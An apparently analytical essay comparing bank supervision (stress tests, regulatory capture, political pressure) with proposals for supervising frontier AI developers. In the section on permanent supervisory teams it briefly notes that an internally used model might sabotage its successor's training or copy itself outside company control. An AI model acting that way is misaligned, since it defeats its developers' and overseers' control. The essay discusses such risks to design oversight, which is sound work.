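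The Fed published detailed proposals for its stress tests in late 2025, including the models' equations and assumptions (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). It adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year the Fed will invite comments on the hypothetical recession used in the tests and on any major change to its models.

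From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest stress test results. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the Fed expects its changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

Averaging delays the rise in a bank's capital requirement even when the bank has actually become riskier. If its projected loss of capital rises from 3 percentage points to 5, the average is 4, so for a year the bank can hold less capital than the latest test alone would require. The delay would be harmless if the jump came only from a change in the Fed's models, but averaging causes the same delay in both cases.

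Michael Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. He had already argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that disclosure would lead to weaker models and "gaming by banks". In an earlier speech, he compared full disclosure to handing out an exam in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

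He fears something similar to what happened with 364-day credit lines. Suppose the Fed's model predicts losses on company loans from the borrower's industry and credit rating, but doesn't account for how much the borrower would suffer if interest rates rose. A bank that knows the formula can choose borrowers who are vulnerable to higher rates and charge them more, without raising its capital requirement. If many banks do this, the model will understate their losses, and they will all be exposed to the same shock. Banks may also stop developing their own risk models, since only the Fed's would affect their capital requirements.

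Public comment also slows the Fed. In February 2026 it froze banks' stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could use revised models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that this left the requirements at outdated levels when a new test could have reflected the banks' current risks.

Banks still have a good case for disclosure. A secret model can contain errors that nobody outside the Fed can find, and a bank that can't predict its capital requirement may hold extra capital as a precaution and lend less. But disclosure improves the test only if the Fed corrects the model faster than banks learn to exploit it, and the new comment process makes that harder.

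Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, has suggested that the Fed stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Supervisors would instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Alternatively, the Fed could publish the test that determines capital and run other tests without advance notice. Banks would then know their requirements but could not prepare for every question. However, supervisors would again have to decide what to do when a bank did badly on a test with no automatic penalty.

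## How open is discretion to capture and political pressure?

A bank can try to game a published rule, but when the outcome depends on an official's judgment, it has a reason to influence the official instead. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) defines regulatory capture as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of something those interests have done. Bank supervisors are an obvious target. The banks under the OCC, the agency GAO audited, made $106 billion in profit in 2017 and can offer examiners attractive jobs.

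Supervisors may also be lenient with banks for reasons outside this definition, such as protecting their own reputations or avoiding a fight with Congress. These motives need different remedies, because banning supervisors from taking jobs at banks doesn't reduce pressure from Congress.

### Forbearance in the savings and loan crisis

The economist Edward Kane developed the best-known account of supervisors' incentives after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when officials left many insolvent S&Ls open while their losses grew. He argued that supervisors had a reason to keep insolvent S&Ls open until they themselves had left government, because closing one would make them look as if they had failed and hurt their chances of a well-paid job afterward.

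Delay is expensive because the owners of an insolvent lender have reason to gamble. Suppose an S&L owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If officials close it today, the insurance fund loses $5 million. If they leave it open, its owners would rather put the money into a property venture that is equally likely to leave the S&L with $106 million or $80 million. The venture loses money on average, but the owners gain $6 million if it succeeds and have nothing left to lose if it fails. The insurance fund loses either nothing or $20 million, an average of $10 million. An official who waits has an even chance that the problem will disappear, and if it doesn't, a successor may have to deal with it.

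Tarullo treats Kane's account as an important but incomplete starting point. Kane also blamed Congress, which pressed supervisors not to close S&Ls, and he accepted that supervisors may not have recognised the danger until it was too late. His argument fits agency heads, who know roughly when they will leave, better than it fits ordinary supervisors, who may have planned to stay and could not overrule a decision to wait.

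Kane's theory is also mainly about banks that are close to failing. Nobody has to gamble on the recovery of a profitable bank, so the theory does little to explain why supervisors tolerate bad management in good times. According to Tarullo, supervisors do not appear to have delayed closures in the same way in 2007–2009, and some economists have since argued that delay can occasionally serve the public during a crisis. The Inspector General reviews that Congress introduced after the S&L failures should discourage delay, since they can embarrass a supervisor who was too patient. In practice, an examiner's superiors and their priorities seem to matter more, because they affect her career sooner.

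### Do examiners trade leniency for jobs?

Examiners may be soft on banks that could later hire them. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for a US bank regulator to test whether banks hire regulators as a reward for leniency or for their expertise. If banks reward leniency, fewer regulators should move to the private sector when and where enforcement is strict. If banks want expertise, more should move, because banks then need people who understand what the regulators want. The economists call this second possibility "regulatory schooling".

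The economists measured strictness by counting the most severe formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, that each agency took in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector around periods of strict enforcement, and the pattern held when the economists compared different states in the same year. They also cite the research on state and federal examiners, which found that state regulators who rated banks more harshly were more likely to move to private jobs.

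These results count against a widespread trade of leniency for jobs, but they can't rule it out in particular cases. An examiner who goes easy on the one bank she hopes to join would hardly affect a statewide total. The measure also counts formal actions, while an examiner would usually favour a bank by not taking action. And a bank facing tough enforcement may want a former examiner for her contacts as well as her knowledge. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". They also point out that the schooling explanation is not entirely benign, because officials might favour complicated rules if expertise in them will be valuable later.

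Their data instead suggest that the agencies struggle to keep good people. About 88% of staff who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. People with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years. The three economists therefore caution that restricting job moves could make it harder to attract the best candidates, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. When supervision depends on judgment, losing the best examiners could do more damage than the occasional favour to a bank.

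### Deference without a bribe

An examiner may also come to see a bank's problems as its managers do, even if the examiner wants nothing from them. The law professor James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in a 2013 essay, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, consider higher in status or know socially. All three could apply to an examiner who spends years in the offices of a prestigious bank.

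Kwak's theory is plausible but hard to test, since an official who agrees with bankers may simply have found their arguments convincing. Before 2007, many economists who did not supervise banks also believed that large banks could manage their own risks.

The most direct evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review what had gone wrong before the crisis. Beim's report described supervisors who showed "excessive deference to banks" and so were less aggressive in finding problems and following them up, according to Common Dreams (2014). Managers wanted consensus, and successive layers of vetting weakened examiners' findings. One supervisor told Beim's team that he had seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job" (CU Times, 2014).

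Some of the people Beim interviewed gave another explanation, that the staff who dealt with the banks lacked seniority, training and confidence. An examiner who doesn't understand a bank's derivatives will tend to defer to the people who do, even if she dislikes them. The interviews also took place at a single institution soon after a disaster, when people were looking for a cause. But supervisors had little reason to invent a story that reflected badly on their own office.

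Reducing contact between examiners and bankers would probably reduce deference, but it would probably also make examiners' ratings less informative. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that ratings contained more information when examiners' offices were close to the bank. The OCC once planned to move its examiners out of large banks' offices to prevent capture. Joseph Otting dropped the plan as Comptroller of the Currency because he considered it impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

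### The 2006 fight over property lending

In January 2006 the US agencies proposed guidance for banks that had lent heavily against commercial property. Banks and members of Congress from both parties objected. At a hearing that September, members told the agencies that restraining this lending would harm economic growth. By Tarullo's count, more than 500 banks failed over the following years, and many had lost heavily on commercial property.

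Despite the pressure, the agencies issued the guidance in December 2006. It included thresholds for identifying banks that had lent too much, but the agencies stressed that these were not limits. Nobody knows whether a firmer version would have saved many banks, because much of the bad lending had already happened. The episode is stronger evidence that supervisors were pressured than that the pressure changed their decisions.

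Pressure also comes from outside the banking industry. In 2023 the agencies proposed requiring more capital against mortgages with small down payments, and many community groups objected because they expected poorer households to get fewer loans. In normal times, borrowers want credit and hardly anybody campaigns for stricter supervision. Tarullo compares this to interest rates, which the public usually wants lower until inflation arrives.

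He suggests that the agencies' independence may have let Congress protect supervision from its own later impatience. Congress gave them broad powers and let them fund themselves, so a committee angry about a lending crackdown could not simply cut their budgets. But independence from Congress does not protect supervision from an agency's own leaders.

### How agency heads change policy without a rule

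Agency heads can carry out the "stealth deregulation" that Tarullo describes by demanding more proof from examiners. For example, they can refuse to approve formal action unless an examiner shows an immediate threat to the bank's capital or a long-running bad practice. Examiners may still raise the problem with the bank, but the bank soon learns that it will face no consequences for doing little to fix it.

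Staff cuts have a similar effect. The Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervision staff by 30% did not change any capital requirement, but it leaves fewer people to check whether banks meet the requirements honestly. The Fed also now requires approval for each horizontal review, so its leaders can block a comparison of banks that might reveal an awkward pattern. Tarullo accepts that some limit was justified, because supervisors had sometimes used these reviews to push every bank towards the same procedures, but he considers the Fed's limit much too broad.

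Junior staff also respond to unwritten signals. Tarullo reports that when leaders are silent about an issue, supervisors spend a lot of time trying to work out what the leaders want.

Lighter supervision isn't necessarily a result of capture. Presidents appoint the heads of these agencies with Senate confirmation, and a new government may reasonably accept more risk in exchange for more lending. The objection is to making the change out of public view. Some of these changes may also be hard to reverse. A later Fed chair could withdraw the memorandum on horizontal reviews in a day, but rebuilding an experienced staff would take years.

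### Slaughter and Cook

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss the people who run these agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not prevent the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent. Similar protections at dozens of agencies are now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

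The FDIC is one of those agencies, and *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump* (Gargano, 2026) describes it as directly affected. The Comptroller of the Currency never had this kind of protection, though a statute bars the Treasury from intervening in the OCC's rules or its cases against particular banks. Tarullo thinks the Court's reasoning probably puts both the FDIC and the OCC under the president's control.

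The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled 5–4 that the president needs cause to remove a Fed governor and must first give the governor notice and a chance to respond. Lisa Cook, whom President Trump had tried to dismiss over allegations of mortgage fraud, could therefore stay in office while her case continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on the history of the country's first two national banks, which it saw as evidence that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy.

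The history is a weaker argument for protecting the Fed's bank supervision than for protecting its monetary policy. But the Court upheld the Fed's structure "with its existing enforcement authorities", which Tarullo reads as covering everything the Fed does now. Two similar banks with different charters may therefore have supervisors with very different degrees of independence.

The rulings matter less for current policy than for future disputes. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order claiming control over independent agencies' regulatory work, including the Fed's bank supervision but not monetary policy. Tarullo sees no sign that the president's appointees resisted, and most of the changes to supervision came before the Court ruled. The Fed planned its staff cuts while its governors were legally protected, so protection from dismissal does not stop a president who can appoint people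 who agree with him. That protection matters most when an official disagrees with the president. An FDIC chair who wanted to restrain a popular kind of lending in an election year would now have to consider whether the president might dismiss him.

### Debanking and reputation risk

Officials can also use discretion to punish. "Debanking" refers to banks closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's politics or line of business, and critics say supervisors have encouraged it. In 2011 the FDIC published a list of merchants it associated with high-risk payments, which included sellers of guns and ammunition alongside payday lenders and frauds. It withdrew the list in 2014 after complaints that examiners were using it to cut lawful businesses off from banking. Cryptocurrency companies made a similar complaint a decade later. Documents the FDIC released in 2025 showed that it had told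 some banks to pause their crypto business and left others waiting months for an answer.

Supervisors often had a financial reason for concern as well. Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, relied heavily on deposits from the crypto industry, and a letter urging it to reduce them would have been good supervision. But an examiner who simply disapproved of crypto might have written the same letter. Banks are also barred from revealing their examiners' comments or telling a customer that they have reported a suspicious payment, so customers can't tell whether a bank dropped them because of a supervisor, a money-laundering rule or its own view of whether they were profitable.

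The concept of reputation risk made this kind of pressure easier to apply, because an examiner could object to almost any unpopular customer by saying that bad publicity might hurt the bank. In 2018 Maria Vullo, then New York State's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion.

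In 2025 the OCC and then the Fed removed reputation risk from their examinations, and the OCC and FDIC proposed a rule to stop supervisors from using it against banks. The change removes a convenient pretext for pressing a bank to drop a customer. Supervisors lose fairly little, because an examiner who fears that bad publicity will cause a run can still cite liquidity risk. An examiner who wants a customer dropped could also cite liquidity risk, but would have to explain how the customer threatens the bank's finances.

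However, the government kept using supervision to influence which customers banks serve. An executive order of August 2025 directed the agencies to look for banks that had denied services on political or religious grounds and take action against them. Protecting customers from discrimination is a legitimate aim, but banks that once worried about serving customers their supervisors disliked now have to worry that supervisors will suspect their motives when they refuse a risky customer.

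### The Anthropic designation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already had a dispute of this kind with the US government. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

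Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

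The rulings concern different statutes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The appeals court's reasoning has some basis, since a military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change how the model behaves. But every developer can change its models, and the government acted against one that had argued with it over contract terms. The Pentagon was a customer in this dispute, not a safety supervisor, but it still used a broad, judgment-based standard against a company whose policies it disliked. Seven weeks after the appeals ruling, the company was still waiting to learn whether the full court would hear the case. A bank in that position would probably have given in much earlier.

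### Do the safeguards work?

Agencies have several defences against capture, and most of them have costs.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Evidence and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating examiners between banks | Prevents loyalty to one bank and brings a fresh view | Examiners differ consistently in strictness, so a new one may see things differently. The old one's knowledge of the bank is lost |
| Cooling-off periods before joining a bank | Make it harder to reward leniency with a job | Data on job moves suggest such rewards are not the main problem. Strict limits may deter good recruits |
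| Horizontal reviews | Show when one bank gets unusually gentle treatment | No direct test. They can push banks towards identical procedures |
| Overlapping agencies | A bank would have to influence two supervisors | Federal examiners corrected lenient state ratings. The bank faces inconsistent demands |
| Outside review | Lets people without ties to the bank check decisions | Inspectors General found real failings, but only after banks had failed |

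The evidence for protection is strongest for overlapping agencies. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners were quicker than state examiners to lower the ratings of banks they both supervised, so without the second agency the more lenient ratings would have lasted longer. But two agencies under the same president protect less against political pressure than against a bank's influence.

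The US government's main study of these safeguards is GAO's audit of the OCC, for which GAO interviewed 69 people who supervised large banks. GAO (2019) noted that the OCC already moved the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years. But examiners did not have to record the discussions that led to important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. If an examiner proposed a matter requiring attention and a manager removed it, there might have been no record of it. When the OCC assessed its own risk of capture, it considered only its media coverage and how often examiners rotated.

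GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three, but it has since carried out seven. Examiners must now explain in writing why a proposed MRA did not reach the bank. This is probably the most useful change, because it addresses the watering down that Beim found in New York. GAO also recommends layers of review as a safeguard, but Beim's report suggests they can make matters worse if every reviewer wants to avoid a fight with the bank. A written record at least lets an outsider see which reviewer removed a finding.

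Two recommendations remain open. The OCC has declined to track the informal suggestions its examiners make to banks, and its project to check for conflicts of interest when assigning staff was behind schedule in October 2024.

The other agencies also had gaps in their safeguards against capture. GAO made six recommendations to the Federal Reserve in 2017, and the Fed replied that it was already managing the risk effectively. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC did not collect information about where departing examiners were going to work, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020). The FDIC therefore could not easily tell whose past examinations to recheck.

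GAO compared the agencies' policies with a framework based on economic theory and the government's standards for internal controls. It did not measure whether supervisors at agencies with better policies made better decisions. An agency could carry out all nine recommendations and still defer to banks, though the deference would be easier to detect.

### What would be different with a few AI companies

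Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, while the US agencies supervise thousands of banks. This would make horizontal reviews easier, since a supervisor could examine the same issue at every company at once, but it would weaken most of the other safeguards. Rotating examiners does little to prevent familiarity when there are only four or five companies to rotate them among. A cooling-off rule that covered every supervised company would bar a former examiner from most of the frontier industry, while a bank examiner barred from one bank can work at hundreds of others.

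The pay gap would also matter more in AI than in banking. Leading AI researchers can earn many times a senior official's salary, and a developer's competitors want to hire the same people who are best able to judge its safety work. Evidence from banking suggests that the pay gap is more likely to produce a weak staff with high turnover than a corrupt one. Inexperienced staff would be prone to the deference that some of Beim's interviewees blamed on a lack of training and confidence, especially while the companies know much more about their models than any outsider.

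Forbearance toward an AI company could mean tolerating inadequate safety measures rather than keeping an insolvent lender open. An official who had accepted the measures would be reluctant to admit a few months later that they were not good enough. If the company was one of very few that the economy or the military relied on, the official would also face an argument familiar to supervisors of the largest banks, that restricting it would do too much damage.

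Political pressure is the greatest concern, because the government is also a customer. A defence department that depends on a model may want the supervisor to treat its supplier gently, or harshly if the two fall out. A supervisor with wide discretion could do either. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire the head of a new AI agency at will, since the Court based the Fed's exemption on a history that no AI agency could claim. Rotation and cooling-off periods were designed to keep companies from influencing their supervisors, and do not protect against pressure from another part of the government.

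## What would supervision by judgment look like at a frontier AI developer?

Banks tolerate supervision because they need a licence to operate. Peter Wills proposes a similar bargain for AI developers in a 2025 article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, and summarises it in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

### Wills's proposal

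A statute would first ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The ban would let supervisors do more than ask for a company's help, because a company that hid its test results could lose the right to train its next model.

Supervisors would begin with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. Wills would also let them read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at every level. Supervisors could then learn about a new capability before the company announced it, and see how the company used its own unreleased models.

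Supervisors' response would depend on what they found. At first they might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could require changes to a system or delay its release, and in an extreme case they could revoke the developer's licence. Michael Bennett, who builds on Wills's work in an essay on the forum LessWrong, says full supervision would also let them undo a deployment. In practice, a company could withdraw a model from its own servers but couldn't recall copies that the public had already downloaded.

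Wills recommends supervising an industry only if it meets three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He argues that frontier AI developers meet them. Fixed rules would soon be out of date, and the most serious risks are still speculative, so a government has good reason to watch closely before it imposes many restrictions.

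The first condition is hard to meet because every alternative must fail. The third depends heavily on whether a government can hire people who understand the technology. Wills accepts that the government probably won't match the industry's salaries, but hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract some good candidates. He also warns that supervisors could act arbitrarily, block useful inventions or take on subjects that other regulators handle better, and that hackers would want the supervisors' files.

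### Teams that stay with one company

Wills's powers could be exercised through annual inspections, but Bennett wants a permanent team dedicated to each developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier. Teams of that size would need 45 to 120 people in total, less than 2% of the number of US bank examiners, though recruiting them would be harder than paying them.

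Bennett's main reason for continuous oversight is that examining a model only when it launches may be too late. Developers concentrate their safety tests around launches, but he expects the worst risks to come from models that a company uses internally, especially to help build later models. Such a model might sabotage its successor's training or copy itself outside the company's control, or somebody might steal it.

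The team would combine light monitoring with occasional detailed investigations. Software could process a constant stream of data from the company's own monitoring systems, while examiners met regularly with its managers and made unscheduled checks. Examiners would want to see the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They would also want to test versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, to see what a user could do after getting past the safeguards. Bennett thinks supervisors would rarely need a company's training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive. He would have examiners run any tests that require full access to a model at the company's offices, so that the government never holds a copy that could be stolen.

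Bennett would have supervisors start with a company's process for managing risk and investigate further when something looked wrong, for example by repeating a safety test that gave a surprising result. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also started with process and never examined the bank's finances closely enough. A team supervising AI companies would therefore do well to repeat some tests routinely, even at companies whose processes looked sound.

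Even a large team of supervisors would depend on information that the company had collected and organised, and employees who want to hide something can talk in person. Bennett replies that other regulators have less access and are therefore easier to evade. That is true, but a government with a permanent team inside a company may also overestimate how well it understands the company.

### Should the law cover companies or models?

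Wills suggests training compute as one way to decide which developers need supervision. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this is a poor test. Its example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in a California bill of the same year. One reason is that newer models improve when they spend longer on each question, and training compute doesn't include that work.

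Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count a failed training run, or the computing power that another model used to generate the training data. Companies could exploit these choices to keep a model just under the threshold, much as banks sold 364-day credit lines. A test based on dangerous behaviour would create a worse incentive, because a developer could avoid supervision by not looking for the behaviour.

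Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. Officials can check spending more easily than compute, and the list of companies that spend that much changes slowly.

They would also place many of the duties on the company as a whole, because some dangers don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish its own safety committee. They contrast drugs, which rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory, with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their models after release. A law about "new models" has to define when an updated model counts as new. A company-wide duty can avoid that question by requiring regular reports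 on any major new capability the company finds in any of its models.

The two men take no position on how strict the duties should be. The mildest version would require developers to publish information about their riskiest activities. A stricter one might require a developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, and the strictest would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power plants. The supervisors Wills proposes could work with any of these, and a spending test would probably strengthen his proposal.

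A spending test will miss dangerous models if they become cheap to build. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expected the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $10 million in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer to this problem.

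Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, combines the two approaches in its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The proposed law would cover a developer that has begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer that builds a dangerous model with less compute would therefore not be covered, however much it spent. To limit this problem, ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold regularly.

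### Private certifiers as the alternative

Ball agrees that regulation should follow the company, but doubts that a single government agency could adapt quickly enough. His alternative has four steps:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers.
2. A developer that wants a certificate chooses one of these bodies, which audits it every year.
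3. Certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. A certifier can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their legal protection. If two companies share a lax certifier and one causes a disaster that leads to the certifier losing its licence, the other loses its protection too, so both have a reason to choose a stricter certifier.

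The penalty may be too severe to use, as closing a bank often was for the early Comptrollers. A commission might be reluctant to strip half the industry of its legal protection over one certifier's carelessness. Ball calls the power blunt and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct.

Voluntary participation is also a problem, because a reckless developer can decline to join and risk being sued. The reward also has little to do with the internal uses that worry Bennett most. A certifier could examine those uses, but the developer would remain liable for any harm from them.

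Ball's proposal still has advantages. Private certifiers could pay higher salaries than a government and try different methods, including using AI to check AI. Government officials would also find it harder to punish a particular developer, since they would not be assessing it. But someone at the certifier would still have to decide whether a developer had taken enough care, so the proposal only moves this judgment from officials to private auditors. It also makes Wills's first condition harder to meet. No government has shown that private certification fails.

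ARI would use private auditors only as a supplement. Government examiners would assess every developer at first, and accredited private firms could take on some of the work later if enough competent ones existed. Developers would pay these firms through a fund that the regulator controls. In the final phase, two firms would examine each area of risk, and the government would choose one of them. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

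### An illustrative management rating

These proposals cover an examiner's powers in more detail than how the examiner would recognise a well-run developer. The 1996 CAMELS definition of good management is a useful starting point, because most of its factors are not specific to banking. The table adapts five of them. It is illustrative, and no agency uses it.

| Factor in bank ratings | Question for an AI developer | Evidence for a good rating | Evidence for a poor rating |
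|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight, and whether one person dominates | Who can stop a release? | Someone outside the product team has written authority to stop one, and has used it | The safety team can only advise, and the chief executive settles every dispute alone |
| Controls, and whether staff follow them | What happens when a model fails a safety test? | Staff record the failure, take the steps that company policy requires and repeat the same test | Staff change the test or the pass mark after they see the result |
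| Accurate information for managers | Do staff concerns reach the board? | Examiners can trace a sample of serious concerns from the first message to the board's papers | The board's papers mention no concerns, but employees describe several in interviews |
| Responsiveness to auditors and supervisors | Has the company fixed past findings? | Examiners repeat the original check and the company passes | The company answers each finding with a new policy, and the same problem returns |
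| Planning for risks from new products | Does the company test a model before its own staff use it? | Testing finishes before internal use begins | Testing gets shorter as models get more capable, and nobody can explain why |

Examiners could start with the policies that many developers have published on how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. An examiner could pick three recent releases, including one that caused an argument inside the company, and compare what happened with what the company had promised in its policy.

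Suppose two developers have each promised extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Each publishes a score of 17% and releases its model with ordinary safeguards. The public has no reason to think one is more careful than the other.

Examiners then read the test logs. The first developer ran the test once and got 17%. The second got 26%, reduced the time allowed for each task and ran the test again. It says the original time limit was unrealistically generous, which may be true. The examiners would want to know when staff first questioned that limit, who approved the change and whether the company retested its older models under the shorter one.

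If an engineer had objected to the limit a month earlier and an independent team had approved the new one, the second developer might deserve a 2 on the CAMELS scale, the same as the first. If changing the limit was first suggested the day after the bad score and the product team approved it, a 3 would be fair. If the managers also kept the 26% from the board, it would be hard to justify anything better than a 4.

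A simple rule would not handle this case well. A ban on changing tests would stop developers from correcting bad ones, while a rule that allowed any documented change would excuse the second developer. Examiners with access to the evidence must also recognise what it means and be willing to act on it, as Silicon Valley Bank's altered models showed.

Some of the evidence is ambiguous. A developer that has never stopped a release may have built only safe models or avoided looking for problems. Staff who don't complain may be satisfied or afraid, so examiners would need to interview them privately, and the staff would need legal protection. Companies can also produce paperwork easily once they know what examiners will ask, as large banks did when they prepared for the Federal Reserve's capital reviews. Evidence deserves more weight when it cost the company something, such as sales lost by delaying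 a launch.

A government could attach Wills's graded powers to the ratings. A developer rated 3 might receive a written finding and a deadline. One rated 4 might have to let the government test each new model before the developer's own staff could use it, and one rated 5 might have to suspend further training. These steps are illustrative too, but without something like them a poor rating would have little effect.

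### Holding a developer to its own promises

ARI has published a fictional account of how its blueprint might work at a company called Unicorn AI, where 10 to 12 examiners work permanently. The lead examiner quickly notices when a test that used to take six weeks takes two, and asks why.

The main dispute in the story concerns hacking. A separate government team has 30 days to test a new model without its safeguards, and finds that it crosses a danger threshold. The company's own tests had found that the model fell just short of it. The lead examiner sends a letter of findings, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. In the meantime, the company stops using the model internally because its published policy requires this.

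This arrangement relies less on officials' opinions, since the government enforces a promise the company wrote itself. It works smoothly in the story partly because the promise includes a clear threshold. A real company that expected enforcement would have a reason to write a vaguer promise. ARI's remedy is for the government to set minimum standards for these policies, but officials would then have to judge whether each policy was good enough.

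### What the law lets officials decide

Existing law gives officials less discretion than Wills or ARI would, especially in the United States. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | What officials can decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Whether a developer has done enough to reduce serious risks |
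| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether a developer has followed its own published policy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to begin in January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 | Which independent evaluators are fit to assess developers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A discussion draft that leaked in October 2026, which Anthropic has said it will revise | Whether to ask a court to block a model |

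The European Union's AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act sets no numerical standard for these duties, so the European Commission's AI Office has to judge what is adequate. The Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

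The Act is weaker on routine access to information. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of open-source software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach in Australia. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the law covers. A permanent team of examiners might hear about such an incident whether or not it met the law's definition, while the AI Office can ask questions only once it knows that something happened.

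US states have concentrated on disclosure. Three have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish a safety policy, but ARI complains that none of these laws ensures the policy is adequate. In California, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own policy, but no official can reject a policy for being too weak, so officials there have much less discretion than bank examiners.

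New York's law is similar, though it places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and could lend the office experienced staff. Amendments moved the law's start to 1 January 2027, although a Hoover Institution paper lists both it and California's law as having taken effect in 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress would have officials supervise the auditors more than the developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties. A developer's duties would depend on its size and would include independent audits, incident reports and a risk management framework (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Evaluators would need a licence and would have to meet federal standards, unlike those in Anthropic's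 draft (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Obernolte's bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's and New York's.

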